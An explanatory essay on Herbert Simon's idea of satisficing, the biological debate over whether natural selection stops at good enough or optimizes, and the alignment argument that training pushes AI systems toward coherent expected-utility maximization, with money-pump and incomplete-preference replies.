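# Natural selection as a satisficer and whether trained AI becomes a maximizer

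## What satisficing means and how Herbert Simon applied it to evolution

Satisficing means choosing the first option that meets a set standard. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics and helped to found artificial intelligence, introduced the term in the 1950s. He offered it as an alternative to the usual view in economics that people are maximizers, who rank every available option and take the best one. Simon thought that people and other organisms mostly cannot do this. In later work, he also denied that natural selection can be relied on to find the best designs.

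Biologists have argued ever since about whether "good enough" describes natural selection. The same question has come up in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Some alignment researchers expect that long enough training will turn AI systems into maximizers. Others answer that evolution, the best-known comparable process, produced no maximizers. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the organism or the process that made it is supposed to be satisficing.

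### The stopping rule

Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* lists what a chooser must do under the economists' theory. The chooser must know which outcomes each action can lead to, assign a value to every outcome, and put all those values in a single consistent order. If outcomes are uncertain, the chooser also needs their probabilities, and can then calculate each action's expected utility, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The maximizer takes the action with the highest expected utility. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these calculations when a choice is at all complex.

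In Simon's replacement, the chooser only has to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The line between them is the aspiration level, a concept Simon took from psychology. Options come up one at a time, and the chooser takes the first that reaches the level. The philosopher of biology Werner Callebaut reduces this to a "stop rule" in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution* (2007). The level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce, so after a long run of failures something eventually becomes acceptable.

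A satisficer also doesn't need a common scale. Someone comparing two jobs by salary, climate and pleasantness of work can set a minimum for each and accept a job that meets all three, without deciding how much salary a better climate is worth. Satisficing can also save a great deal of effort. Simon tried it on two chess positions in which the next sixteen moves, eight by each player, could be expected to allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. Because he was looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he needed to examine fewer than 100.

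Simon illustrated the difference between a satisficer and a maximizer with the sale of a house. The seller considers $15,000 acceptable. On each of three days, one buyer offers $14,000, $16,000 or $25,000, with equal probability. The seller cannot go back to a refused offer and must accept whatever is offered on the third day. The first buyer offers $16,000.

A satisficer with an aspiration level of $15,000 accepts the $16,000 offer. A maximizer of the expected price works backward from the last day, as Simon does in an appendix. If the house is still unsold on the third day, the expected price is the average of the three possible offers, about $18,333. On the second day, the maximizer would therefore accept only $25,000, so the expected price at the start of that day is one third of $25,000 plus two thirds of $18,333, or about $20,556. This is more than $16,000, so the maximizer refuses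 the offer and waits. Over many such sales, the maximizer would average about $22,040 and the satisficer about $20,260.

Both sellers use a cut-off price, so they may look alike. But the maximizer calculated the cut-off from the probabilities of all future offers. In Simon's account, an ordinary seller doesn't know those probabilities and instead starts with a high price, then adjusts it after seeing what buyers offer.

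One might reply that satisficing is then just optimal search by someone who takes the time and effort of searching into account. Simon (1978), in his Nobel lecture, *Rational Decision-Making in Business Organizations*, partly concedes this, saying that a chooser whose aspiration level adapts might in the long run make the same choices as an optimal searcher. The economist Sidney Winter had already objected to equating the two in 1964, writing in a passage Callebaut quotes that this serves "merely to push the crucial problem back a stage". An optimal searcher has to know the relevant probabilities, recognize the type of search problem and work out the right procedure for it, and nobody has explained how a chooser with limited information and computing power would do that. Winter's objection seems right about the procedure, but it leaves open whether a satisficer's choices are often close to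 the best available, a possibility that matters later for what selection could be expected to build.

In 1956 Simon published a sequel that extended the argument from people to organisms in general. He compared psychologists' theories of learning with economists' models of rational choice. The learning theories assumed far simpler choice mechanisms, and they accounted for behavior somewhat better in the few situations where the two had been compared. Simon called these data scanty but concluded that organisms "adapt well enough to 'satisfice'; they do not, in general, 'optimize.'" He was describing how organisms make choices, such as where to feed or when to stop looking, not the process that gave them their habits of choice.

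### Does selection imply optimization?

That process is natural selection, in which heritable traits that raise an organism's fitness tend to become more common over generations. Fitness is an organism's expected reproductive success, usually measured relative to its competitors. Simon took up the subject in the second chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* because of an argument in economics.

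In *The Sciences of the Artificial*, Simon (1996) cites the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman for the argument that, even if no manager calculates the profit-maximizing output, firms that decide badly in a competitive market go bankrupt, and the survivors will be those that act *as if* they were maximizing. The Friedman source is *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (Friedman, 1953), the best-known defense of economic theories whose assumptions are unrealistic. Simon reports that Friedman thought the gap between the satisfactory and the best was of no great importance.

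Alchian's claim was weaker than Simon's summary suggests. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, denied that "maximize profits" can guide a firm under uncertainty, since each action has a range of possible results and the ranges overlap. The market selects firms that make positive profits, and those profits go to firms that do better than their actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if everyone loafs. Alchian imagines thousands of travelers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. The example makes a good case that selection can produce fitting behavior without reasoning, but it shows only that the surviving road has gasoline, not that it is the best road. Alchian did allow that repeated trials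 and the survival of firms near the optimum may push the survivors toward it. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, read Alchian as denying that firms can be rational maximizers but holding that markets "adopt" the firms that fit best.

Simon examines the stronger claim that survival of the fittest firms or organisms implies optimization. The question matters to biologists because they had begun to use optimization techniques from management science to predict what natural selection produces. Simon considers this legitimate only if optimization reliably leads to the same end points as selection.

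The simplest scheme of evolution has two parts, a generator and a test. The generator produces new forms, in biology mainly through genetic mutation and the crossover of chromosomes. The test is natural selection, which removes forms that fit the environment poorly. The test can compare only the forms the generator has supplied, and the generator works by altering what already exists, so the scheme does not survey all possible forms.

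The difference between local and global maxima therefore matters. A local maximum is a design that no small change improves, though a distant design may be better. Simon observes that every hill in California is a local maximum of altitude, but only Mount Whitney is the global maximum. A walker can reach a local maximum by going uphill until no step leads higher, which in San Francisco may mean finishing on Nob Hill. Finding the global maximum is exceedingly hard except on very special terrain. Gradient descent, the standard method for training the neural networks behind modern AI, follows a similar rule but goes downhill. It uses the local slope to repeatedly adjust a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that most reduces a measured error.

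Simon also calls selection myopic. Each step makes the evolving organism fitter in its present environment, and selection doesn't favor a change that reduces fitness now, even if it might make an improvement possible later. Even a visible higher peak can be out of reach if a deep valley of lower fitness lies in between. Simon's example is a society that uses English measures. It would surely choose the metric system if it were starting afresh, but the cost of switching comes immediately and the benefits come later. If people discount future benefits, the switch may never seem worthwhile. A lineage of organisms is in a worse position than the example implies, because it can't see the other peak as people can.

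The discussion so far has treated the landscape as fixed. In nature, much of a species' environment consists of other species that are also evolving, so the peaks move. Simon had gone further in a 1983 book that Callebaut summarizes. New species create new niches, or ways of making a living, and other species then evolve to fill them, so there is no reason to suppose that life is near a stable equilibrium. If that is right, the optimum is not a fixed target. Explaining why a species is as it is requires knowing its history, and Simon concludes that there is no reasonable sense in which such a system is "fittest".

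Simon cites Winter's 1964 article, *Economic Natural Selection and the Theory of the Firm*, as an earlier challenge to economists' equation of selection with optimization. Together with Winter's point about search, this challenge weakens the case for maximizing, because firms cannot compute the best course and competition need not lead them to it. Selection among firms can accumulate improvements only if something carries successful behavior forward, as genes do in organisms. Richard Nelson and Winter later proposed that standard operating procedures do this, passing from one generation of employees to the next. Firms can also copy one another's procedures, which speeds up the process, but Simon still sees no easily predictable equilibrium, much less an optimum.

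This argument shows that we cannot conclude a result is the best possible just because selection produced it. It does not show that results are usually far from the best. That depends on how many local maxima a real landscape has and how much lower they are than the highest peak. These are empirical questions, and Simon offers analogies but no measurements.

### Three claims under one name

Simon closes the discussion by calling the adaptation of firms and species heuristic search (search by rules of thumb), "hence of local optimization or satisficing". The "or" is unfortunate. Getting stuck on a low hill and stopping at a set standard are different things, and the statement that selection is a satisficer can mean either of them, or something else again. It can mean:

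- **The threshold claim:** selection improves a trait until it is good enough and then stops.
- **The local-maximum claim:** selection keeps improving a trait while small improvements are available, and so reaches only a nearby peak.
- **The built-satisficer claim:** selection produces organisms that satisfice when they choose.

Selection can get stuck at local maxima without stopping at a threshold, and vice versa. For example, six designs in a row, each one small change from the next, might have fitness 2, 4, 6, 3, 5 and 10. A process that starts at the left and accepts every improvement stops at 6 because the next design is worse. It has no threshold for what is good enough, so it would stop there even if some outside measure rated anything below 8 as poor. A process that stops once fitness reaches 4 would stop at the second design, which isn't a maximum because the third is better.

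We can't infer from either claim how the resulting organisms choose. Selection also acts on traits that involve no choice, such as shells and bones. Where it does act on behavior, a bird that inspects every nest site in its territory and takes the best is a maximizer over those sites. This may be true even if its lineage is stuck on a low peak or selection stopped refining its habits long ago. Conversely, a process that always found the fittest possible design could produce satisficers. If comparing options takes time and energy, the fittest animal may well be one that takes the first adequate nest and starts breeding. Simon's concession in the Nobel lecture matters here because a chooser with a well-tuned aspiration level may do as well as any chooser could, once the time and energy spent searching are counted.

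Of the three claims, the threshold claim has the least support in Simon's writings. The closest he comes to it is a remark in his Nobel lecture that a firm's survival requires "positive profits rather than maximum profits", which is also Alchian's criterion. But Alchian ties positive profits to doing better than one's rivals, so the standard rises whenever the rivals improve. When Simon discusses Darwinian evolution, he describes the organism becoming fitter at each step and mentions no level at which the steps stop. Biologists themselves took up the question of whether anything in biology sets such a level. The local-maximum claim, by contrast, is the main argument of Simon's discussion of selection, and it follows from the mechanism wherever the landscape has many peaks.

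Simon's 1956 statement, and the reason he gives for it, support the claim that selection built satisficers. The real economic actor accepts good-enough options, Simon writes, "not because less is preferred to more but because there is no choice". The same chapter has one worked example of selection favoring a mental shortcut. People who readily accept information and advice from their group, a trait Simon calls docility, do not have to learn about hot stoves by touching them. Docility increases their fitness even if the group sometimes uses it to get them to act against their own interests, as long as they lose less fitness than they gain. Docility is not strictly satisficing, because it involves no aspiration level, but it shows how limits on knowledge and computation could lead selection to favor a simple rule over a full calculation. On that reading, satisficing is an adaptation to those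 limits, and an organism with different limits might choose differently.

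## Whether natural selection stops at good enough

Biologists on every side of this argument agree that organisms are imperfect. Imperfection alone doesn't support the threshold claim, that selection stops once a trait is good enough, because a trait can also stay imperfect when a better version never arose, or when one arose and chance eliminated it.

### The case against optimal design

*The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979) makes the best-known case against seeing organisms as optimal designs. The title refers to St. Mark's Cathedral in Venice, where a dome rests on four rounded arches. Any dome built this way leaves four tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. Mosaics fill the spandrels of St. Mark's so well that a visitor might think the architect made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin thought that many biologists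 made the same mistake about the traits of organisms. They were criticizing adaptationism, a family of views that give natural selection the central place in explaining those traits. They wrote that adaptationists divide an organism into traits, suppose that selection has optimized each one for some function, and attribute any shortfall to a trade-off with another trait.

Part of the complaint was about evidence. The biologist Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterward. The returning males were less aggressive each time, both to the dummy and to their mates. Barash concluded that males guard against rivals mainly while a rival could still father the chicks. But the males might have got used to the dummy, and Barash could have checked by showing it to some males for the first time after the eggs were laid. Another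 team repeated the experiment on a related species and found no such guarding. It suggested that males of that species had fewer replacement mates available and so risked being left without one if they drove a mate away. Gould and Lewontin objected that a theory is of little use if no result can count against it.

Gould and Lewontin did not deny that selection is the most important mechanism of evolution, but they wanted biologists to take other explanations seriously, including history. Humans are not optimally designed for walking upright, for example, because much of the human body plan evolved in animals that walked on four legs. History can also determine which of several equally good solutions evolves. The West Indian land snail *Cerion* has white, thick, squat shells on windy, rocky coasts. It can develop a white shell in two ways, a thick one in two and a squat one in three, and all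 twelve combinations occur in the Bahamas. Gould and Lewontin saw no point in asking why one island's combination is better than another's.

Richard Dawkins, a prominent adaptationist, also rejected perfection. Al-Shawaf and Zreik (2020), in *Richard Dawkins on Constraints on Natural Selection*, list six constraints that Dawkins described in *The Extended Phenotype*:

- Time lags: a species may fit conditions that have since changed.
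- History: selection modifies existing structures and cannot start afresh.
- Costs and materials: what an animal spends on one trait it cannot spend on another.
- Genetic variation: selection cannot favor a variant that has never arisen.
- Levels of selection: what benefits a gene may harm the organism that carries it.
- Unpredictable environments: a design that suits most years may fail in an unusual one.

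The giraffe's laryngeal nerve shows how history constrains selection. It runs down the neck, makes a U-turn and comes back up to the throat. Zimmer (2010) explains in *Dawkins gets inside the giraffe's neck* that the route makes sense because the nerve originated in fish, which have no necks. As necks grew longer, evolution gradually modified the old route instead of replacing it. Giraffes get by with the detour, but they have it because a direct route was not among the small changes available. Similarly, each constraint on Dawkins's list can keep a better design from spreading, but none of them is a level of quality at which selection stops.

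### What optimality models assume

Biologists often predict traits with optimality models, which find the best option under stated constraints and a stated measure of success. One possible objection to these models is that organisms are imperfect. Queller (1995) thought that several authors had already answered Gould and Lewontin's arguments and called their paper a polemic. Orzack and Sober (1994) gave a more useful reply in *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism*, which treated optimality as a possible finding rather than an assumption.

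Orzack and Sober ask only whether a trait is locally optimal, meaning better than the realistic alternatives for that kind of organism. Elephants that could fly would escape predators more easily, but the lack of flying elephants doesn't affect whether an elephant's other traits are locally optimal. A biologist might claim that selection played some part in a trait's evolution, that it was an important cause, or that it explains the trait by itself and the trait is locally optimal. Orzack and Sober define adaptationism as the view that the strongest of these claims is true of most traits above the molecular level.

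Testing that claim requires checking whether the model predicts a trait's value, not just the direction in which it differs from the average. The prediction must also hold for individuals, since a population can match a predicted average even if none of its members behaves as the model predicts. A female digger wasp, *Sphex ichneumoneus*, can dig a nest or enter one dug by another female, and she makes about a dozen such decisions in her six-week life. In New Hampshire, the mix of digging and entering matched the model's prediction, and individual females did not differ significantly in their mix. Orzack and Sober accept this as evidence of optimal behavior. The same model failed for a population in Michigan. In another wasp, *Nasonia vitripennis*, the proportion of sons and daughters mostly changed in the predicted direction, but the numbers were off and genetic strains differed. Selection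 was clearly important there, but the evidence did not support optimality.

Among hundreds of published tests, Orzack and Sober found only these two sets of studies that could distinguish selection having an important influence from selection producing an optimal result. They thought forty or fifty such studies might settle the matter, perhaps within ten years. About sixteen years later, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Adaptationism* still listed only studies from the same two sets, so how often selection reaches even a local optimum was largely unmeasured.

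Most users of optimality models may not need to know whether selection stops at good enough. Potochnik (2008), in *Optimality Modeling in a Suboptimal World*, distinguishes two uses of these models. In the strong use, biologists claim that selection was the only important influence on a trait. In the weak use, they claim only that the model represents selection's contribution correctly, so the trait need not be at its optimum. But the model must still include the right alternatives. Suppose running on two legs would suit kangaroos better than hopping. The first steps toward running would make a kangaroo worse at getting around, so a model with running as the optimum is little help in predicting how kangaroos will evolve. Potochnik thinks biologists seldom intend the strong use, and cites as evidence that they check a model's assumptions about fitness and heredity far more often than they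 check whether the trait is at its optimum.

Genetics can even keep a population from reaching a local peak. Birch's *Fitness maximization* gives the example of the sickle-cell gene. One copy protects against malaria, but two copies cause anemia. Selection cannot give everyone exactly one copy, because parents with one copy each will have some children with two and some with none. So selection settles on a mixture that includes people with poor combinations. In this case, no change in gene frequencies could raise the population's average fitness. In other models, where several genes interact or a gene's effect depends on how common it is, selection can lower average fitness or stop at a point that isn't a peak. These results count against Simon's picture of selection as a hill climber, but they do not support the threshold claim, because where selection stops depends on how genes combine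 and not on whether the organisms are good enough.

### Better rivals and the role of chance

The basic objection to the threshold claim is that fitness is relative. Two types of asexual organism may both survive comfortably while one leaves 101 offspring for every 100 left by the other. If the type that leaves more offspring starts as 1% of the population, it will make up 99% after about 920 generations. The other type eventually disappears, even though it could have survived indefinitely on its own.

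Selection can continue even when the improvement doesn't help the species. Gould and Lewontin quote a hypothetical case from Lewontin's other work, in which a mutation doubles the number of eggs an animal lays. The mutation spreads quickly because its carriers have more young than their neighbors. But if food is limited, the extra young die and the population is no larger than before. It may even shrink if the extra young attract a predator.

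Carmel and Ben-Haim (2005), in *Info-Gap Robust-Satisficing Model of Foraging Behavior*, draw the opposite conclusion from relative fitness. They describe the search for an advantage over competitors as satisficing, because an organism only has to beat its rivals, not be the best possible. Competition indeed doesn't guarantee the best possible design. But a satisficer would stop after beating its rivals, whereas a lineage continues to change because its members compete with one another and any improvement among them can spread.

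There is one sense in which selection does lose its grip. Most new mutations disappear by chance while they are still rare, even if they are useful. Gould and Lewontin point out that a mutation with a fitness advantage of *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through a whole population, so a 1% advantage gives a 2% chance. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, gave a more general treatment of this probability. For a single new mutation in a population of *N* individuals, each with two copies of every gene, the chance is

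(1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−4Ns))

where *s* is the advantage from one copy and two copies give twice as much. The formula also assumes that all *N* individuals contribute to the next generation as in an idealized population. A mutation that makes no difference to fitness has a chance of 1 in 2*N*, because each of the 2*N* copies of the gene is equally likely to be the ancestor of all later copies. The table compares such a neutral mutation with two others, one that raises fitness by one part in 100,000 and one that lowers it by the same amount.

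| Population size | Neutral | Slightly helpful | Slightly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 | about 1 in 16,500 | about 1 in 24,600 |
| 10 million | 1 in 20 million | about 1 in 50,000 | practically zero |

In the smaller population, the helpful mutation is only about 1.2 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful mutation about 0.8 times as likely, so which one spreads is mostly luck. In the larger population, the helpful mutation is about 400 times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and the harmful one has almost no chance. The larger population also produces a thousand times as many new mutations for selection to act on.

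This is the closest that evolution comes to a threshold. As a trait improves, the remaining improvements may become so small that chance outweighs their advantage, and the trait then stops improving. But the limit comes from chance and population size, and the quality of the trait does not appear in the formula. A mutation with a given advantage is equally likely to spread whether it improves a poor eye or an excellent one, and an improvement too small to matter in a population of 10,000 can matter a great deal in a population of 10 million.

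Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the bacterium *E. coli* directly tests whether selection stops at good enough. Lenski started twelve populations from a single ancestral strain in 1988, and researchers have kept them growing on limited glucose ever since, moving 1% of each population to a fresh flask every day. They also freeze samples at intervals, so they can revive the ancestor and let its descendants compete against it. The ancestor was already good enough to survive and multiply in the flasks, so if selection stopped there, its descendants should have improved little.

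Instead, they kept improving. In 2013, Michael Wiser, Noah Ribeck and Lenski reported on the first 50,000 generations in *Long-Term Dynamics of Adaptation in Asexual Populations*. By generation 50,000, the bacteria were growing about 70% faster than the ancestor when the two competed. The gains had become much smaller over time, but a curve that keeps rising ever more slowly fitted the record better than one that levels off. No finite record can rule out a ceiling, and the conditions favor selection because the environment stays the same and each population has several million cells even just after a transfer. A small population in a changing environment might stall much sooner, but that would be for the reasons Kimura and Dawkins gave. The bacteria show no sign that selection stops once they are good enough.

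### Do foraging animals satisfice?

Even if selection does not satisfice, it may have produced animals that do. Biologists have debated this mainly in relation to foraging. Optimal foraging theory predicts how animals should search for food if selection has shaped them to do it as well as possible, usually by getting energy at the highest rate. In 1992 the ecologist David Ward argued that the theory lacked alternatives and proposed Simon's satisficing as one.

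Part of Ward's evidence was a study of ground squirrels in which only 63% foraged optimally. The other 37% had fewer offspring, yet selection had not eliminated them. Ward also cited an experiment by Peter Nonacs and Lawrence Dill on the ant *Lasius pallitarsis*. Colonies fed full-strength liquid food did not grow significantly more than colonies fed the same food at half strength. Ward suggested that ants could therefore satisfice by treating the two foods alike.

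Nonacs and Dill (1993), in *Is Satisficing an Alternative to Optimal Foraging Theory?*, replied that the ants had not satisficed. When two feeding sites differed only in the strength of the food, the colonies consistently preferred the stronger food. In the main experiment, foragers were more likely to die at the site with richer food. The difference in expected colony growth per load of food explained about 82% of the variation in which site the ants used (R² = 0.819), while the difference in calories was not a significant predictor. The colonies used both sites equally when the extra growth from the richer food roughly made up for the workers lost in getting it.

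This is good evidence that the ants were not just meeting a minimum. Nonacs and Dill tested several optimality models against one another and, based on their data, rejected two, one in which colonies maximize energy and one in which they minimize deaths. By Orzack and Sober's standard, though, a strong correlation shows that selection was important, but not that each colony behaved optimally.

Nonacs and Dill objected more generally that satisficing makes no testable predictions. If it means doing enough to survive and reproduce, every living animal's ancestors did it. If it means meeting some higher minimum, researchers have to specify that minimum before looking at the behavior. Ward had also suggested that animals short of time or information use rules of thumb. Nonacs and Dill answered that animals with better rules would displace those with poor ones, and that a good rule may be optimal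 for an animal that has to decide within a second.

That answer works against Ward's proposal as a rival to optimality, but it does not show that animals maximize when they choose, since satisficing may itself be the best rule. Optimal foraging theory also has some of the problem that Nonacs and Dill saw in satisficing. They grant that although particular models can fail, the idea of a global optimum behind the models is a tautology, which no experiment can refute. Gould and Lewontin had objected to much the same thing.

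Carmel and Ben-Haim responded to the demand for a testable model by comparing satisficing with the marginal value theorem. The theorem is a standard result in optimal foraging theory about when an animal should leave one patch of food for another. In their version, the animal should leave when it expects to gain more elsewhere in the time remaining, after subtracting the energy used on the trip.

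Their satisficing animal needs a minimum amount of energy and doesn't know how wrong its estimates of the two patches are. It chooses the patch where its estimate could be off by the larger percentage and still leave it with enough. Suppose an animal has 100 minutes left to feed. It expects 9 joules a minute where it is and 10 elsewhere, and the trip uses 50 joules. It expects to gain 900 joules by staying and 950 by leaving, so under the marginal value theorem it should leave. But if it needs only 300 joules, the current patch could be 66.7% worse than expected and still provide enough. The new patch could be only 65% worse, because the animal also has to recover the energy used on the trip, so the satisficer stays. If it needs 600 joules, the figures are 33.3% and 35%, and it leaves.

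The satisficing model therefore predicts a longer stay than the marginal value theorem does when an animal is in a below-average patch with plenty of time left and modest needs. Carmel and Ben-Haim collected 26 studies that compared actual stays with the theorem's predictions. In 19 studies the animals stayed longer than predicted, in 4 they stayed about as long, and 3 studies fitted neither model. The animals included bats, pigeons, guinea pigs and sunfish. Random error is unlikely to explain such a lopsided result, which is strong evidence against the simple version of the theorem.

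It is much weaker evidence that the animals were satisficing. The studies did not measure the animals' minimum needs, which Carmel and Ben-Haim say was not feasible. They inferred that needs were low because the animals lived in mild conditions and none died in the laboratory experiments, although some studies kept animals at 80–90% of their normal weight. Without a figure for the minimum, the satisficing model cannot predict how long an animal should stay, only that it should stay longer than the theorem predicts. This is an easier test to pass than the theorem's, which required matching a specific number. The count also hides mixed results. In one study of great tits, stays matched the theorem in five experiments and were 20–50% longer in seven, but the whole study was counted as support for satisficing.

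Other optimality models may also explain the long stays. The simple theorem leaves out many possible disadvantages of leaving a patch, such as the danger of meeting a predator on the way. Nonacs had reviewed most of the same studies in 2001, and he and several of the original researchers found that predictions agreed with the data once they added one factor or another. Carmel and Ben-Haim regard such additions as ad hoc, but they grant that their own model involves optimization, since the animal trades energy against the reliability of getting enough. An animal that behaves as their model predicts accepts less energy than it might have had, but it is still a maximizer in the sense that it chooses the most reliable option available.

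A better experiment would vary how much food the animals need while keeping the patches and the distance between them the same. In the example above, raising the need from 300 to 600 joules makes the satisficer leave, while the marginal value theorem's prediction stays the same. However, a richer optimality model that includes the risk of starvation might also predict the switch. To find out whether an animal satisfices in Simon's original sense, researchers would have to observe whether it stops searching at the first option above some level when it could easily have inspected others.

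## The argument that training produces expected-utility maximizers

Whether or not evolution built maximizers, some alignment researchers expect AI training to do so. Their main reason is the coherence argument, which Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, traces to Steve Omohundro, who sketched it in 2008, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who developed it. It has three premises:

1. An agent with incoherent preferences can lose things it values through a series of trades that it willingly accepts.
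2. Training, or the agent's own efforts to correct itself, removes the faults that cause such losses.
3. What remains is a maximizer of the worrying kind, which pursues a fixed goal across many situations.

### How incoherent preferences lead to losses

Preferences are coherent if they satisfy the axioms of expected-utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic set, which Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, states in terms of lotteries. A lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. There are four axioms:

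- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries, so it either prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
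- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, mixing both with the same third lottery in the same proportion does not change that preference.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M* exactly when

Σ *L*(ω)*u*(ω) ≥ Σ *M*(ω)*u*(ω)

Here ω runs over the possible outcomes, and *L*(ω) is the probability of ω under *L*. The agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. It need not calculate anything, as long as its choices fit this pattern. *Utility Engineering* (2025) looks for this pattern in language models.

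The theorem is not about losses, but money pumps connect it to them. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money for each trade it wants. It starts with A and 10 units. It pays one unit to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again, but only 7 units. Two more rounds leave it with A and 1 unit.

Bales finds no money pump for agents that violate the continuity axiom. Such an agent might refuse to accept any risk of an outcome C, however small. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% chance of C, a 0.01% chance, or a far smaller one. These payments may be unwise, but each one reduces the risk of C, so the agent has no guaranteed loss.

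### Agents that cannot compare every option

The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a more damaging objection in 2023, which concerns completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences has gaps, which are pairs of options where it neither prefers one nor is indifferent. Someone who is indifferent between two $10 bills will prefer either one if it comes with an extra dollar. But someone with a gap between a career in music and one in medicine will probably still be unable to choose if music pays a dollar a year more.

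Suppose an agent prefers A to A−, a slightly worse version of A, but has no preference between B and either of them. It might swap A for B and then B for A−, ending up with A− when it could have kept A. Its preferences don't require either swap, though. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent would then refuse A−, which is consistent with its preferences because it does not prefer A− to B.

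The same rule would stop the losses of the agent with cyclic preferences, but after giving up A for C, that agent would have to refuse B, even though it prefers B to C. The money pump is therefore a stronger objection to cyclic preferences than to incomplete ones. Giving up completeness also weakens the case for the other axioms. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the philosopher Johan Gustafsson's money-pump arguments, the most extensive available, use completeness to derive the rest.

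The best reply comes from Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, who treat an agent with gaps as a committee whose members each have a veto. They imagine themselves, John and David, sharing a pizza and valuing three of the toppings as follows:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| David | 1 | 3 | 2 |

They change the topping only if both prefer the new one. Both like pepperoni more than mushroom, but John vetoes a change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes a change from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose the pizza starts with mushroom half the time and anchovy the other half, and they are then offered either anchovy in place of mushroom or pepperoni in place of anchovy. If they use their vetoes, John averages 1.5 and David 2. If they agree in advance to accept either change, they get anchovy as often as before but pepperoni instead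 of mushroom, and their averages rise to 2 and 2.5. When the two offers are not equally common, they can get the same kind of improvement by accepting each with a suitable probability. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that an agent with incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones.

They acknowledge some gaps in the argument. For example, John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they make their agreement. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, considers an agent that plans ahead throughout. The agent compares whole plans, rules out any it likes less than another available plan, and follows one of the rest. Petersen proves that this procedure avoids the losses, even under uncertainty. In the pizza example, the agent would rule out refusing both changes, because accepting both is better for John and for David. It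 could still accept both changes, only the first, or only the second, and it has no preference among these three plans.

The agent's preferences are therefore still incomplete. Wentworth and Lorell identify a disadvantage of deciding one trade at a time, which an agent can avoid by planning. Bales suspects that a money-pump argument for completeness succeeds when used to predict how advanced AI will behave, but does not develop the case.

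Training might also produce complete preferences because of how developers collect the data. Developers often train models on people's choices between two responses. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the usual way of collecting these choices because people have to pick one response and cannot say that the two are incomparable.

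### Does training remove the faults?

Levine suggests that competition may, over time, select for agents that are well described as maximizing something, because inconsistent agents lose resources. This resembles the economists' argument that surviving firms act as if they were maximizing profit, and both arguments depend on how strong the selection is.

Whether training removes cyclic preferences depends on how often they lower the agent's score. The agent with cyclic preferences loses 3 units each time someone takes it around the cycle. If this happens once in 10,000 training episodes, the average loss is 0.0003 units per episode. An unrelated improvement that earns 0.01 units in every episode is worth about 33 times as much. Removing the cycle may also require extra computation. If that computation lowers the score by 0.001 units per episode, removing the cycle raises the average score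 only if someone would otherwise take the agent around it more than once in 3,000 episodes. If this never happens in training, the cyclic preferences don't affect the score.

Training should therefore be good at removing inconsistencies that waste effort on common tasks, but poor at removing those that only an unusual series of offers would expose. Bales similarly suggests that AI systems may come close to maximizing expected utility in environments like those they were trained in.

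An agent might also correct its own inconsistent preferences. According to AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), it would have to detect the inconsistency, face a large enough risk of loss to make the problem a priority, respond by becoming more coherent, and be able to change its preferences. An advanced AI system may be better able than a person to change its preferences, but it could still fail to meet any of the other conditions.

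Bales doubts that removing every exploitable fault would be worth the trouble. A fault usually does little harm unless someone knows about it, wants to exploit it and has the right goods to trade. Such a person could often exploit a perfectly coherent agent too, by lying to it or threatening it. Effort spent on coherence also can't go toward other improvements, such as a better understanding of financial markets, which might protect the agent more. Maximizing expected utility exactly takes an unmanageable amount of computation if the agent distinguishes many possible states of the world, although the agent may be able to approximate it.

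Another problem arises when an AI system designs its successor. Suppose the designer prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and makes the successor coherent by having it prefer A to C. The successor will then pay to swap C for A, even though the designer prefers C.

Company boards show that inconsistent preferences can survive fierce competition. A three-member board can vote for X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X, even if each member's preferences are transitive. Companies still let boards decide by majority vote, presumably because the losses are small or the benefits are larger. Bales concludes that pressure to avoid exploitation will probably push AI systems closer to maximizing expected utility, but not all the way, and mainly in the situations they are likely to meet.

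### Why selection can favor choices that look irrational

Biologists have found that selection can even favor choices that appear to violate the axioms. Houston, McNamara and Steer (2007) modeled an animal whose best choice depends on its energy reserves and the foods it can expect to find later. They showed that an animal that maximizes its fitness can have cyclic preferences. McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014) got a similar result for an animal that maximizes its rate of food intake when the foods available now help predict what will be available soon.

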